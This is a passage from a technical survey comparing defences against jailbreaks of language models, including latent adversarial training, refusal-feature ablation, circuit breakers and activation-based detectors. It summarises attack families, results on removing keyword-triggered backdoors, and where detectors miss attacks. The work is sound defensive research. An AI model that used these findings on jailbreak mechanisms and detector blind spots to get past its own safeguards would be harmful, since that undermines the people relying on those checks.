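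Activations vary continuously, so an algorithm can find a damaging δ by repeatedly stepping in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This is much easier than searching over words. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which used LAT as a baseline, set ε to 6 and took 16 such steps before each round of model updates.

The untargeted attack only makes the refusal unlikely, so the model might produce nonsense instead. In targeted LAT, the attack chooses the δ within the limit that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), where ỹ is a particular harmful answer. Training then makes the refusal y more probable despite that perturbation. Embedding-space adversarial training runs the same loop on the token embeddings, before the first layer.

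### Unforeseen failures

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested the untargeted version on problems absent from training. They used the perturbations to stand in for inputs that nobody had thought of, and did not expect real attackers to have access to a model's activations. They compared LAT with random perturbations and with adversarial training on pixels or, for text, embeddings.

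On an image classifier, LAT gave the best trade-offs between normal accuracy and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack not used in training. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, it beat embedding-space training by only about 1% on a combined measure of normal and robust performance. Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, hidden behaviours set off by specific triggers, and tried to remove them without using the triggers. In Llama 2, LAT removed the trojans better than embedding-space training with one dataset and worse with another.

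Adversarial training against small pixel changes usually made the image classifier more vulnerable to the other 18 kinds of attack. LAT, embedding-space training and even random perturbations made the trojans harder to remove in some runs on Llama 2. Training a model to resist one attack can therefore make it less robust to another. The study did not include jailbreaks, and LAT's results depended heavily on the choice of layer.

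### Aiming for a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed the targeted version and had more success with trojans. They took five models that gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword, and trained them on data without the keywords. One model's average safety score on prompts with its keyword was −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 with LAT added. LAT helped with all five keywords, so targeted training can evidently fix a failure without an example of the input that causes it. However, a keyword is much simpler than a nested story.

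To train models against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues used harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Their refusal training raised the probability of the refusal and lowered that of the harmful answer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbed the activations after layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at the same time, with a separate limit for each layer, and only on the prompt tokens.

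They tested plain requests, PAIR, prefilled answers, two methods of optimising strings (AutoPrompt and GCG), and many-shot jailbreaking combined with GCG. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives results for the model trained with embedding-space training and LAT as well as refusal training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both latent methods |
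|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, ASR | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, ASR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answers, ASR | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, ASR | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG, ASR | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG, ASR | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training on plain requests accounts for most of the improvement against every attack except PAIR, which succeeded more often after that training. The large drop in the success of prefilled answers probably comes from the part of the loss that lowers the probability of harmful answers. That part trains the model on tokens in the middle of a harmful answer, and a prefilled opening makes the model continue from such a point.

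The latent methods cut the remaining attack success rate by at least half on all five jailbreaks, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The Llama 3 experiment added embedding-space training at the same time as LAT, so it does not isolate LAT's contribution. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues also tried embedding-space training alone, and adding LAT to it gave the best average robustness for the same amount of computation. The combination also did at least as well as R2D2, the adversarial training against GCG suffixes, on all but one measure, with less than 1/700 as many passes through the model.

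Their checks of the grader suggest that in some cases most of the answers it counted as successful attacks were harmless, so the true success rates may be even lower. But they could still jailbreak the trained Llama 3 by hand. In one example, the user mentions a history lesson, asks about the background of a weapon, and then asks how to make it. This simple wrapper resembles the past-tense questions that jailbroke R2D2.

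### Removing the refusal direction

LAT has to search for a new perturbation for every batch of training examples. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced the search with a calculation. They average a layer's activations at the last token of the user's message over harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

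r = average h on harmful requests − average h on harmless requests.

The vector r is the refusal feature. Their method, ReFAT, divides r by its length to get a direction r̂, and removes that direction from the activations on some of the harmful requests during training:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

In the two-activation example, suppose r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the weights. The request's activations (0, 1) have a component of 0.8 along r̂. Subtracting 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which scores 3 × (−0.48) + 4 × 0.36 = 0. The model can no longer use this direction to recognise the request as harmful, so training makes it rely on other signs as well. Training changes the activations, so ReFAT recalculates r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

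Yu and colleagues chose this direction because their measurements suggested that several kinds of jailbreak weaken it. Each update in their method takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

They trained on 5,000 plainly stated harmful requests, so the training included no human-written jailbreak templates or PAIR rewrites. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three graders.

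| Model and attack | Original | Refusal training | Embedding-space training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, templates | 7.1% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B, templates | 72.9% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 45.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 7B, templates | 26.2% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemma 7B, PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | 14.8% | 8.8% |

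On Mistral and Gemma, ordinary refusal training stopped most of the templates without any examples of them, and the internal methods added little or nothing on Gemma. This resembles the experiment in which clean requests from AART protected Llama 3.1 against personas. Internal perturbations made a much clearer difference against PAIR. In the same tests, the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released had an ASR of 20.7% on PAIR and 6.3% on the templates. In their own tests, its ASR on PAIR was 3.3%, so the result depends heavily on how researchers run and grade the attack.

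ReFAT failed when GCG suffixes pushed Llama 3 into answering in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions. They suggest using more varied ones, but developers would then have to choose which kinds of instructions to include, which is a smaller version of the problem of choosing which jailbreak formats to train on.

### How circuit breakers differ

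Circuit breakers also train on internal states, but there is no adversary. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, take harmful answers and train the model so that its activations on them no longer resemble those of the original model. For harmful text the loss is

max(0, cosine similarity between h_new and h_original),

and for harmless text it is the distance ‖h_new − h_original‖. If the original activations on a harmful answer were (3, 4), activations of (4, −3) would bring the first loss to zero, because the two vectors are perpendicular. Nothing in this loss specifies what the model should write instead, so a harmful answer may simply become incoherent partway through.

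Latent adversarial training (LAT) starts from a harmful request and trains the model to refuse it despite a perturbation to the model's activations. Circuit breakers have no adversary and act on the content of the answer, whatever prompt led to it. Activation consistency training also has no adversary, and trains the model so that its activations on a wrapped prompt match those on the clean one.

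On Mistral, circuit breakers cut the attack success rate from 77.4% to 6.8% for human-written jailbreaks, from 95.0% to 4.9% for prefilled answers and from 69.5% to 23.3% for PAIR, with almost no loss in conversation quality. Zou and colleagues separately trained on one category of harm at a time. Protection carried over best to similar categories, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms. Developers who use circuit breakers may not need to list jailbreak formats, but their training data does need to cover a broad range of harmful content.

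Zou and colleagues also attacked the input embeddings directly and succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) raised the success rate to 100% with a few simple changes to that attack, so the low figure evidently reflected a weak attack. An attacker needs access to the model's weights for this, so the result does not show that ordinary prompts would work as well.

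### Adding prompts that lead to harmful answers

Perturbations cover only the neighbourhood of each training prompt. If the training prompts are all blunt requests, a very different prompt may lie outside every neighbourhood. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) therefore generate more varied prompts before applying the perturbations.

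Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. Given the start of a harmful answer, the diffusion model fills in a prompt that could plausibly come before it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model. They then ran embedding-space adversarial training on those prompts, limiting the number of search steps but not the length of a perturbation. They call the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT).

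The table shows their results on Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and "any attack" counts requests for which at least one attack succeeded. The last column is the compliance rate on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | PAIR | GCG | Best-of-N | Filled-in prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
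| Embedding-space | 13% | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 15% | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 9% | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| Filled-in prompts, no perturbations | 13% | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Embedding-space training, LAT and circuit breakers had looked strong against PAIR and GCG, but they gave little protection against filled-in prompts, a family none of them had trained on. DAT did far better, though it had trained on filled-in prompts, so its 32% rate measures resistance to new examples from a known family. On Qwen2.5-14B, that rate was 14%.

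Training on filled-in prompts and training with perturbations seem to protect against different attacks. Training on the prompts without perturbations left best-of-N almost as effective as before. Embedding-space training without those prompts stopped best-of-N completely but hardly affected the success of the filled-in prompts. Adding more effective prompts also gave better protection. When Hu and colleagues kept the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour, 61% of the filled-in attacks succeeded, compared with 22% when they kept the 16 most effective, at the same level of compliance. With just one effective prompt per behaviour, 54% succeeded.

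The expected loss on real prompts provably differs from the loss on generated ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average difference between the real and generated distributions of prompts that lead to a given harmful answer. The bound is useful only if the generator is accurate, which is hard to establish for formats that nobody has invented yet.

### Training against several kinds of harmful answer

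Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for a different reason in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*. Targeted LAT pushes the model towards one prewritten answer, and ReFAT removes one direction, which tends to make the model comply directly. DAT varies the prompts but still aims at fixed answers. Real jailbreaks also elicit harmful answers as fiction, code or text in other languages, and a model that has learned to recover only from direct compliance may not recover from these.

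Their attack has no target answer. It starts with K random directions v₁, …, v_K and adds one at a time, scaled by a strength λ, to the activations of every token at layer 10. It then measures how the activations at layer 20 change. The assumption is that earlier layers mainly represent meaning, while later layers settle how to respond. Averaging the change over a batch of harmful requests gives a vector c_k for each direction, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix C. The attack adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values:

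‖C‖_* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

Suppose two directions each cause an average shift of length 1. The nuclear norm is about 1.4 if the shifts are identical (singular values √2 and 0) and 2 if they are perpendicular (singular values 1 and 1). The objective therefore favours shifts that are large, consistent across requests and different from each other. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all the directions while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

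In a trace with 64 directions, the share of harmful answers rose from 17% with random directions to about 70% after a few steps. Some learned directions produced role-play, others code or other languages, and others plain compliance. The method found these directions without any jailbreak prompts.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. The attack figures are average StrongREJECT scores out of 100, not success rates. TAP resembles PAIR. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz evolve or alter prompt templates. In the few-shot attack, another model writes prompts from examples. CodeChameleon disguises the request as an encrypted coding task.

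| Measure | Original | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| AutoDAN | 38.8 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| GPTFuzz | 25.7 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Few-shot | 18.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Other languages | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
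| Borderline harmless prompts refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Win rate on ordinary instructions | 50% | 47.5% | 46.9% | 47.3% | 48.5% |
| Average accuracy on academic tests | 79.4% | 75.1% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

The CodeChameleon row is the most informative. The earlier methods greatly reduced the scores for optimised strings and templates but barely affected this format, while target-free LAT cut its score by almost three-quarters. The pattern was the same on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. However, targeted LAT did better than target-free LAT against few-shot attacks on Llama 3, and three of the four other training methods led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts on Mistral.

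The over-refusal comparison may favour the new method, because Chen and colleagues included 1,000 borderline OR-Bench prompts in their training data and measured over-refusal on other OR-Bench prompts. If the other methods were trained without this data, that could explain much of the difference.

The paper attributes the improvement to the variety of directions. In an experiment on Qwen, 64 of the most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as a full set of 512, and both did better than one targeted direction. But the paper reports no comparison with 64 similar directions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of having more than one direction.

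### Over-refusal in independent tests

Outside tests of LAT agree fairly well that it lowers attack success, but they disagree about over-refusal. On XSTest, Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3 answered 97.2% of harmless prompts before LAT and 98.0% after, while Hu and colleagues reported that compliance fell from 66.0% to 44.4%. Their figures for the original model are so far apart that the two groups must have measured compliance differently. Chen and colleagues found that LAT raised Llama 3's refusals of borderline harmless prompts from 10.0% to 38.4%.

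Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran targeted LAT on the newer Qwen3-8B in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. The resulting model refused 99% of a particularly hard set of harmless prompts, compared with 53% for the original. The near-perfect compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues reported therefore does not hold for harmless requests that look more dangerous. Their test also relied on phrase matching, so it may have missed some refusals.

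Merzouk and colleagues also tried LAT without harmful requests. They trained the model to disagree with 66 statements of undesirable personality traits, such as insulting people, while the perturbations pushed it to agree. The training took minutes on a single processor and reduced the ASR on Qwen3-8B to nearly zero for plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak. The model had seen neither the requests nor the attack families in that training, so its resistance generalized to new ones.

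A low ASR need not mean that the model understood harm better. Versions trained with the statements' labels reversed or shuffled could also reach a low ASR, though with a severe loss of general knowledge. Practising disagreement under pressure may also have made the model more reluctant in general. The successful version refused 66% of the hard harmless prompts, 13 percentage points more than the original. That increase is much smaller than LAT's, so reluctance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

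### Whether a perturbation can stand in for a format

A story or a fake transcript adds tokens to a prompt, and the model uses them when it processes the request. The perturbations in targeted LAT add no tokens. They can imitate part of a story's effect, because the story also shifts the activations on the request, but the story's shift may exceed the limit on the perturbations. In the two-activation example, the model refuses a request with a score of 6 under every perturbation of length 1. If a format shifts the activations by 2 in the worst direction, the score falls to −4 and the model complies.

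Many perturbations also correspond to no possible prompt. Because real inputs cannot produce every internal state, Casper and colleagues made their attack more realistic by keeping each perturbed activation within the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch. Training against impossible states could contribute to over-refusal, since the model learns to refuse when little evidence of harm remains. Chen and colleagues note that all these methods, including their own, explore only straight lines from the model's current state, whereas real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated paths.

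The training data for LAT, embedding-space training and ReFAT contained no jailbreak prompts, so nearly every attack in these experiments belongs to a family the models had not seen, unless it appeared in earlier safety training. The defences transferred best to machine-optimised strings. This makes sense because GCG searches for a string that makes a compliant answer likely, and targeted LAT searches for a perturbation with the same effect. The defences transferred much less well to coding tasks and hardly at all to filled-in prompts, which do not come from such a search.

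There is little evidence that this training works against the formats attackers reuse most. Fu and Wang's embedding-space training nearly eliminated successful nested role-play attacks on Mistral, but it also badly damaged the model's ordinary answers. Sheshadri and colleagues tested many-shot transcripts only in combination with GCG strings. Targeted LAT can't train against requests split into innocent questions, because its internal attack needs a harmful answer to aim for and none of the questions has one on its own.

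## Whether different attack formats share a mechanism inside the model

Perturbing a model's activations can replace training on many formats only if those formats have similar effects inside the model. One hypothesis is that most jailbreaks suppress a single refusal mechanism. If so, strengthening that mechanism should protect against every format, including new ones, and developers might need few or no wrapped examples. Another hypothesis is that different attack families use different mechanisms. Training would then carry over only between families that share one, and developers would need examples of each kind.

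Different attacks could also prevent refusal through different mechanisms. Suppose a model rates how harmful and how fictional a prompt seems, and refuses if harm minus fiction is above zero. A plain harmful request rated 3 for harm and 0 for fiction scores 3, so the model refuses. A story leaves harm at 3 but raises fiction to 4, for a score of −1. A cipher hides the harm, so both ratings and the score are 0. Both attacks lower the refusal score, and a researcher who measured only that score would conclude that they share a mechanism. Adding 2 to every score would make the model refuse both attacks, but it would also refuse harmless requests, which score 0 just as the cipher does. A detector for high fiction ratings would catch the story but miss the cipher.

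### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence for a single mechanism comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They calculated the refusal direction as ReFAT does, from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In 13 open chat models, removing it from the activations made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They also found that machine-optimised suffixes suppress this direction.

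These experiments show that models depend on this direction when refusing plain requests, but not that stories or fake transcripts work by suppressing it. Distraction from the request doesn't seem to be the common mechanism either, since *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* found that wrappers drew attention away from the request about as much when models refused as when they complied.

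The detector HiddenDetect offers a rough way to compare attacks by measuring how closely a prompt's activations match a refusal vector, which is based on the words that typically open refusals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it on ten attacks in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* and reported its AUROC (another name for AUC). On Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.990 for GCG suffixes and 0.337 for jailbreaks collected from real users. On Llama 3 8B, it was 0.088 for SAA, which adds an optimised suffix to a template. This means that an SAA prompt matched the refusal vector less closely than a harmless prompt did about 91% of the time.

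The spread in scores suggests that the attacks suppress this signal to different degrees. SAA seems to have suppressed it strongly on Llama 3, while GCG left it clearly visible on Mistral. But some of those GCG prompts may have failed to jailbreak Mistral, which would also leave the signal intact.

### Vectors and probes taken from one family

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested whether a vector from one class of jailbreaks could weaken others. The vector was the difference between a model's activations on those jailbreaks and on the same requests in plain form. Subtracting it while the model answered also made jailbreaks from quite different classes less effective. Successful jailbreaks tended to make prompts look less harmful in the model's activations, which could be the common mechanism.

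Kirch and colleagues found much less transfer in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, from the same year. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were accurate on the methods they were trained on but often did poorly on held-out ones. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different methods work through different features of the prompt.

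Both results could be right, because subtracting a vector only has to restore the refusal, however the attack bypassed it, while a probe has to detect something about the attack itself. A probe may also fail on a new attack family because it learned the style of its training prompts.

The most consistent transfer figures come from models that accept both images and text. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied harmful text requests that models answered more often when an image came with them. They defined a jailbreak direction d as the unit vector from the average activations on refused prompts to the average on successful jailbreaks. For each new prompt, they calculated how far the image had moved the activations along d:

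s = (h with image − h without image) · d.

If the cosine similarity between the image's shift and d was above 0.2, they replaced h with h − s × d, which removed only the part of the shift that pointed towards a jailbreak.

They extracted directions from three datasets of harmful prompts and tested each direction on all three. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Test prompts | No defence | Direction from HADES | Direction from MM-SafetyBench | Direction from RedTeam2K |
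|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 84.9% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 11.7% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| RedTeam2K | 49.8% | 21.9% | 20.5% | 20.2% |

Changing the source of the direction moved the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 1.7 percentage points. Wei, Li and colleagues also took directions from single categories of harm, such as violence or financial harm, and tested each on the other four categories. The average ASRs were within 1.8 points of those for the original direction. Adding the direction made the model comply with 68% to 80% of the prompts it had refused, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction of the same size.

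However, every prompt in the dataset comparison paired plainly harmful text with an image containing a generated picture and harmful keywords, so the comparison tested unseen requests in a known format. The direction from HADES also worked against attacks that differed more, including transformed images and shuffled instructions, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism. It cut the attack success rate of these attacks on LLaVA from 64–85% to 9–15%. It was less effective when attackers moved the harmful words from the text into the image, leaving a success rate of 35.3% on HADES. All these attacks used images, and the method cannot stop text-only jailbreaks because it corrects only the shift that an image causes.

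Wei, Li and colleagues argue that the models detect the harm but still fail to refuse. Successful jailbreaks remained easy to tell apart from harmless prompts by the models' activations. If they are right, training only needs to connect that detection to a refusal, whereas if the wrapper makes the prompt seem less harmful, training must first teach the model to detect harm despite the wrapper. They also point out that many jailbroken answers contained safety warnings, but their search terms included phrases such as "please note that", which are common in harmless answers.

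### How far plain requests can go

*AttentionSwitch* is the strongest evidence that a defence may not need examples of each format. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and selects about 20% of the attention heads. While the model reads the prompt, the defence multiplies each selected head's output by a factor between 1/5 and 5 that depends on that head's activations. Its smaller training set had only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

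Models trained on plain requests alone rejected 96.44% of attacks, averaged over five models, compared with 96.58% for training on an equal mix of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases, up from 8.6% without the defence. If models had to learn to refuse separately in each format, training on plain requests alone should have done much worse.

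But the averages cover nine kinds of test prompt, six of which are machine-optimised strings and one of which is plain harmful requests. Even without the defence, the models rejected 71% of the prompts. The results are clearer when separated by attack, so the table shows the share of prompts rejected for each, averaged over the five models.

| Harmful training examples | Human-written jailbreaks | PAIR | Optimised strings | Over-refusal |
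|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.2% | 48.9% | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 94.4% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.9% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 11.1% |
| GCG suffixes | 93.7% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Mix of all three | 88.7% | 92.3% | 98.1% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests alone gave substantial protection against human-written jailbreaks and PAIR, more than training on the mix, which contained only five examples of each type. The high average therefore does not come only from results on optimised strings.

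Training on human-written jailbreaks worked best, however. PAIR attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% after training on plain requests, although none of the training examples came from PAIR. Over-refusal rose by less than one percentage point. The near-tie between plain requests and the mix therefore understates how much wrapped examples can help. When the mix contained 60 harmful examples instead of 15, the trained model rejected 98.3% of human-written jailbreaks, but *AttentionSwitch* does not report results for 60 plain requests alone.

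The plain-only version also benefited indirectly from attack data, because the researchers tuned the method's settings on all three kinds of prompt. When PAIR could keep rewriting its prompts against the defended models, the models rejected only 81.5%. The researchers did not separately test nested role-play, fake transcripts or split requests. The over-refusal test used plain questions with alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football, so it would not show whether the models had started refusing harmless stories.

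Which attention heads training selects could provide more direct evidence about the mechanism. Repeated training runs on the same mix shared 71% to 79% of their selected heads, whereas random selections would share about 20%. If training on stories selected the same heads as training on optimised strings, that would support a common mechanism, but the paper does not make this comparison.

### Detecting families that were absent from training

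A detector's success on unseen attack families may reflect a shared mechanism, but it can also have a simpler explanation. Nayan, Ji and colleagues built AdvGuard to stop users from extracting a developer's hidden instructions to a chatbot (*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, 2026). AdvGuard links similar messages in a user's session and classifies the pattern of links. When they left each attack family out of training in turn, AdvGuard still detected an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false positives.

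AdvGuard sees only the users' messages, so this result isn't evidence about what happens inside the model. The families probably look alike because the attacks in all of them repeatedly rephrase the same demand. A jailbreak that needs only one prompt would leave no such pattern, and AdvGuard doesn't use the links until there are 30 related messages. Its leave-one-out test may also have been relatively easy, because recall ranged from 91% to 100% when the researchers mixed attacks into ordinary traffic.

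Zhang and colleagues designed a detector, MTK, that uses activations and needs no jailbreak examples. It compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts the references by distance from the new prompt and records the average position of the ten nearest harmless ones. If those ten are the nearest references overall, their average position is

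(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5.

If three harmful references are closer than all of them, the average is 8.5. An algorithm trained on the sequences that harmless prompts produce across the layers then flags unusual sequences. Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers.

MTK averaged an AUROC of 0.940 over ten attacks and four models, and beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 attack-model combinations. A common mechanism would explain this well. But a detector with a high AUROC isn't necessarily useful. If every attack scored higher than 94 of 100 harmless prompts and lower than the other six, the AUROC would be 0.94, yet a threshold that flagged only five harmless prompts would catch no attacks.

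Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK and other detectors on 12 attack families, with thresholds intended to flag 5% or 1% of real users' harmless prompts. They trained the linear probe on MTK's plain references. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those from known safe and unsafe prompts. The perplexity detector flags improbable text and does not check the model's activations for harm. The table gives averages over four models.

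| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught, 5% limit | Attacks caught, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.94 | 62% | 21% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 57% | 31% |
| GradSafe | 0.87 | 53% | 20% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.76 | 30% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 20% | 13% |

At the 1% limit, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on any model. The published version of MTK may also have been lucky, since its random seed gave the best or second-best average AUROC out of 50 seeds on every model.

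MTK's misses were concentrated in particular attack families, which differed between models. With the 5% limit on Llama 3, MTK caught 95.6% of AutoDAN's evolved templates, 86.2% of attacks that split a request into parts for reassembly, and 0.2% of SAA prompts. On Mistral, it caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of AutoDAN's templates and 12.4% of the split requests. If all these attacks left the same trace in a model's activations, MTK should have caught them at more similar rates.

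Some of the misses are less significant than they look. On Llama 2, a slightly looser threshold would have raised SAA detection from 11.4% to 100% and false positives from 5.4% to 7.6%. Other misses are harder to reconcile with a common mechanism. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references ahead of the nearest harmless ones than harmless prompts did, the opposite of the pattern MTK was designed to detect. On Llama 3, the linear probe ranked SAA prompts only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.586).

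Tehabsim and colleagues also put 850 different harmful requests into the SAA format. MTK caught 0.7% of them on Llama 3, but 96.9% once the researchers removed the suffix. The requests were the same, so the suffix must have hidden them from the detector.

In another experiment, they replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with prompts in the SAA format, none of which appeared in the test. At the 5% limit, the effect on detection was:

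| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other 11 families, before | Other 11 families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

Adding SAA examples to the detector's references greatly improved detection of SAA on three models, but detection of the other attack families fell. On Llama 2, replacing the references with ordinary harmful prompts caused a similar fall, so the SAA examples were probably not the cause there. On Mistral, ordinary replacements lowered detection of the other families only to 41.7%, so the SAA examples caused most of the fall. The experiment changed a detector's references, not a model's weights, so training a model on one format may not weaken its resistance to others in the same way. Developers who add a new format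 to a detector like this one should retest it on the formats it already caught.

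## Tests by adaptive attackers and on deployed systems

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the attacks, often from public collections, before they tested the defence. A real attacker can watch a prompt fail, change it and try again. Han and colleagues tested consistency training against an attacker that learned this way, but researchers have tested few of the other defences against one.

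### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

Companies can train a model to refuse a published jailbreak prompt or block it with a filter, but these steps may not affect a reworded version. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore wrote new prompts based on ideas from public jailbreaks for *AI Security Leaderboard*.

Averages over a fixed set of attacks can also mislead. Suppose two defences each have an average ASR of 10% over ten attack families. Every family works 10% of the time against the first defence, while one family always works against the second and the other nine never do. An attacker who picks a family at random and tries once has a 10% chance against either defence. An attacker who tries all ten on the same request has about a 65% chance of at least one success against the first (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the attempts are independent)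 and a 100% chance against the second. The second defence is easier to repair, though, because its developer has only one more family to defend against.

### Attacks adapted to each defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They used automated searches guided by the defended system's responses, and held a contest with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

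| Kind of defence | Number | ASR with automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

One of the trained defences had a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on a standard set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised it to 96%. Circuit breakers, which Nasr and colleagues count as training on attacks, had an ASR of 100%. This defence trains on harmful answers and does not depend on a list of formats, but that evidently did not make it robust.

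Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with the history of image recognition. In that field, training on a fixed set of altered images failed against new attacks, and only training that kept searching for new alterations gave meaningful robustness. Even then, the models resisted only the kinds of alteration included in the search. The results are therefore stronger evidence against training once on a fixed collection of jailbreak formats than against repeated adversarial training.

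Ten of the 12 defences faced prompt injection, in which hidden instructions come from a third party, and only two faced jailbreaks. The attackers also had ample computing power, because the study was designed to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need. On a selected group of tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task.

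### Three evaluations with different attacks

One attack can have a higher success rate than another just because it makes more attempts. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, corrected for this when they compared 19 attacks and 15 defences. They sorted the attacks into groups, gave every attack in a group the same number of queries per request, and counted a request as a success if any query worked. With a budget of 15 queries, an attack with three versions would get five tries with each. They also sent the plain request as many times as the attacks in each group, which showed how often repetition alone worked.

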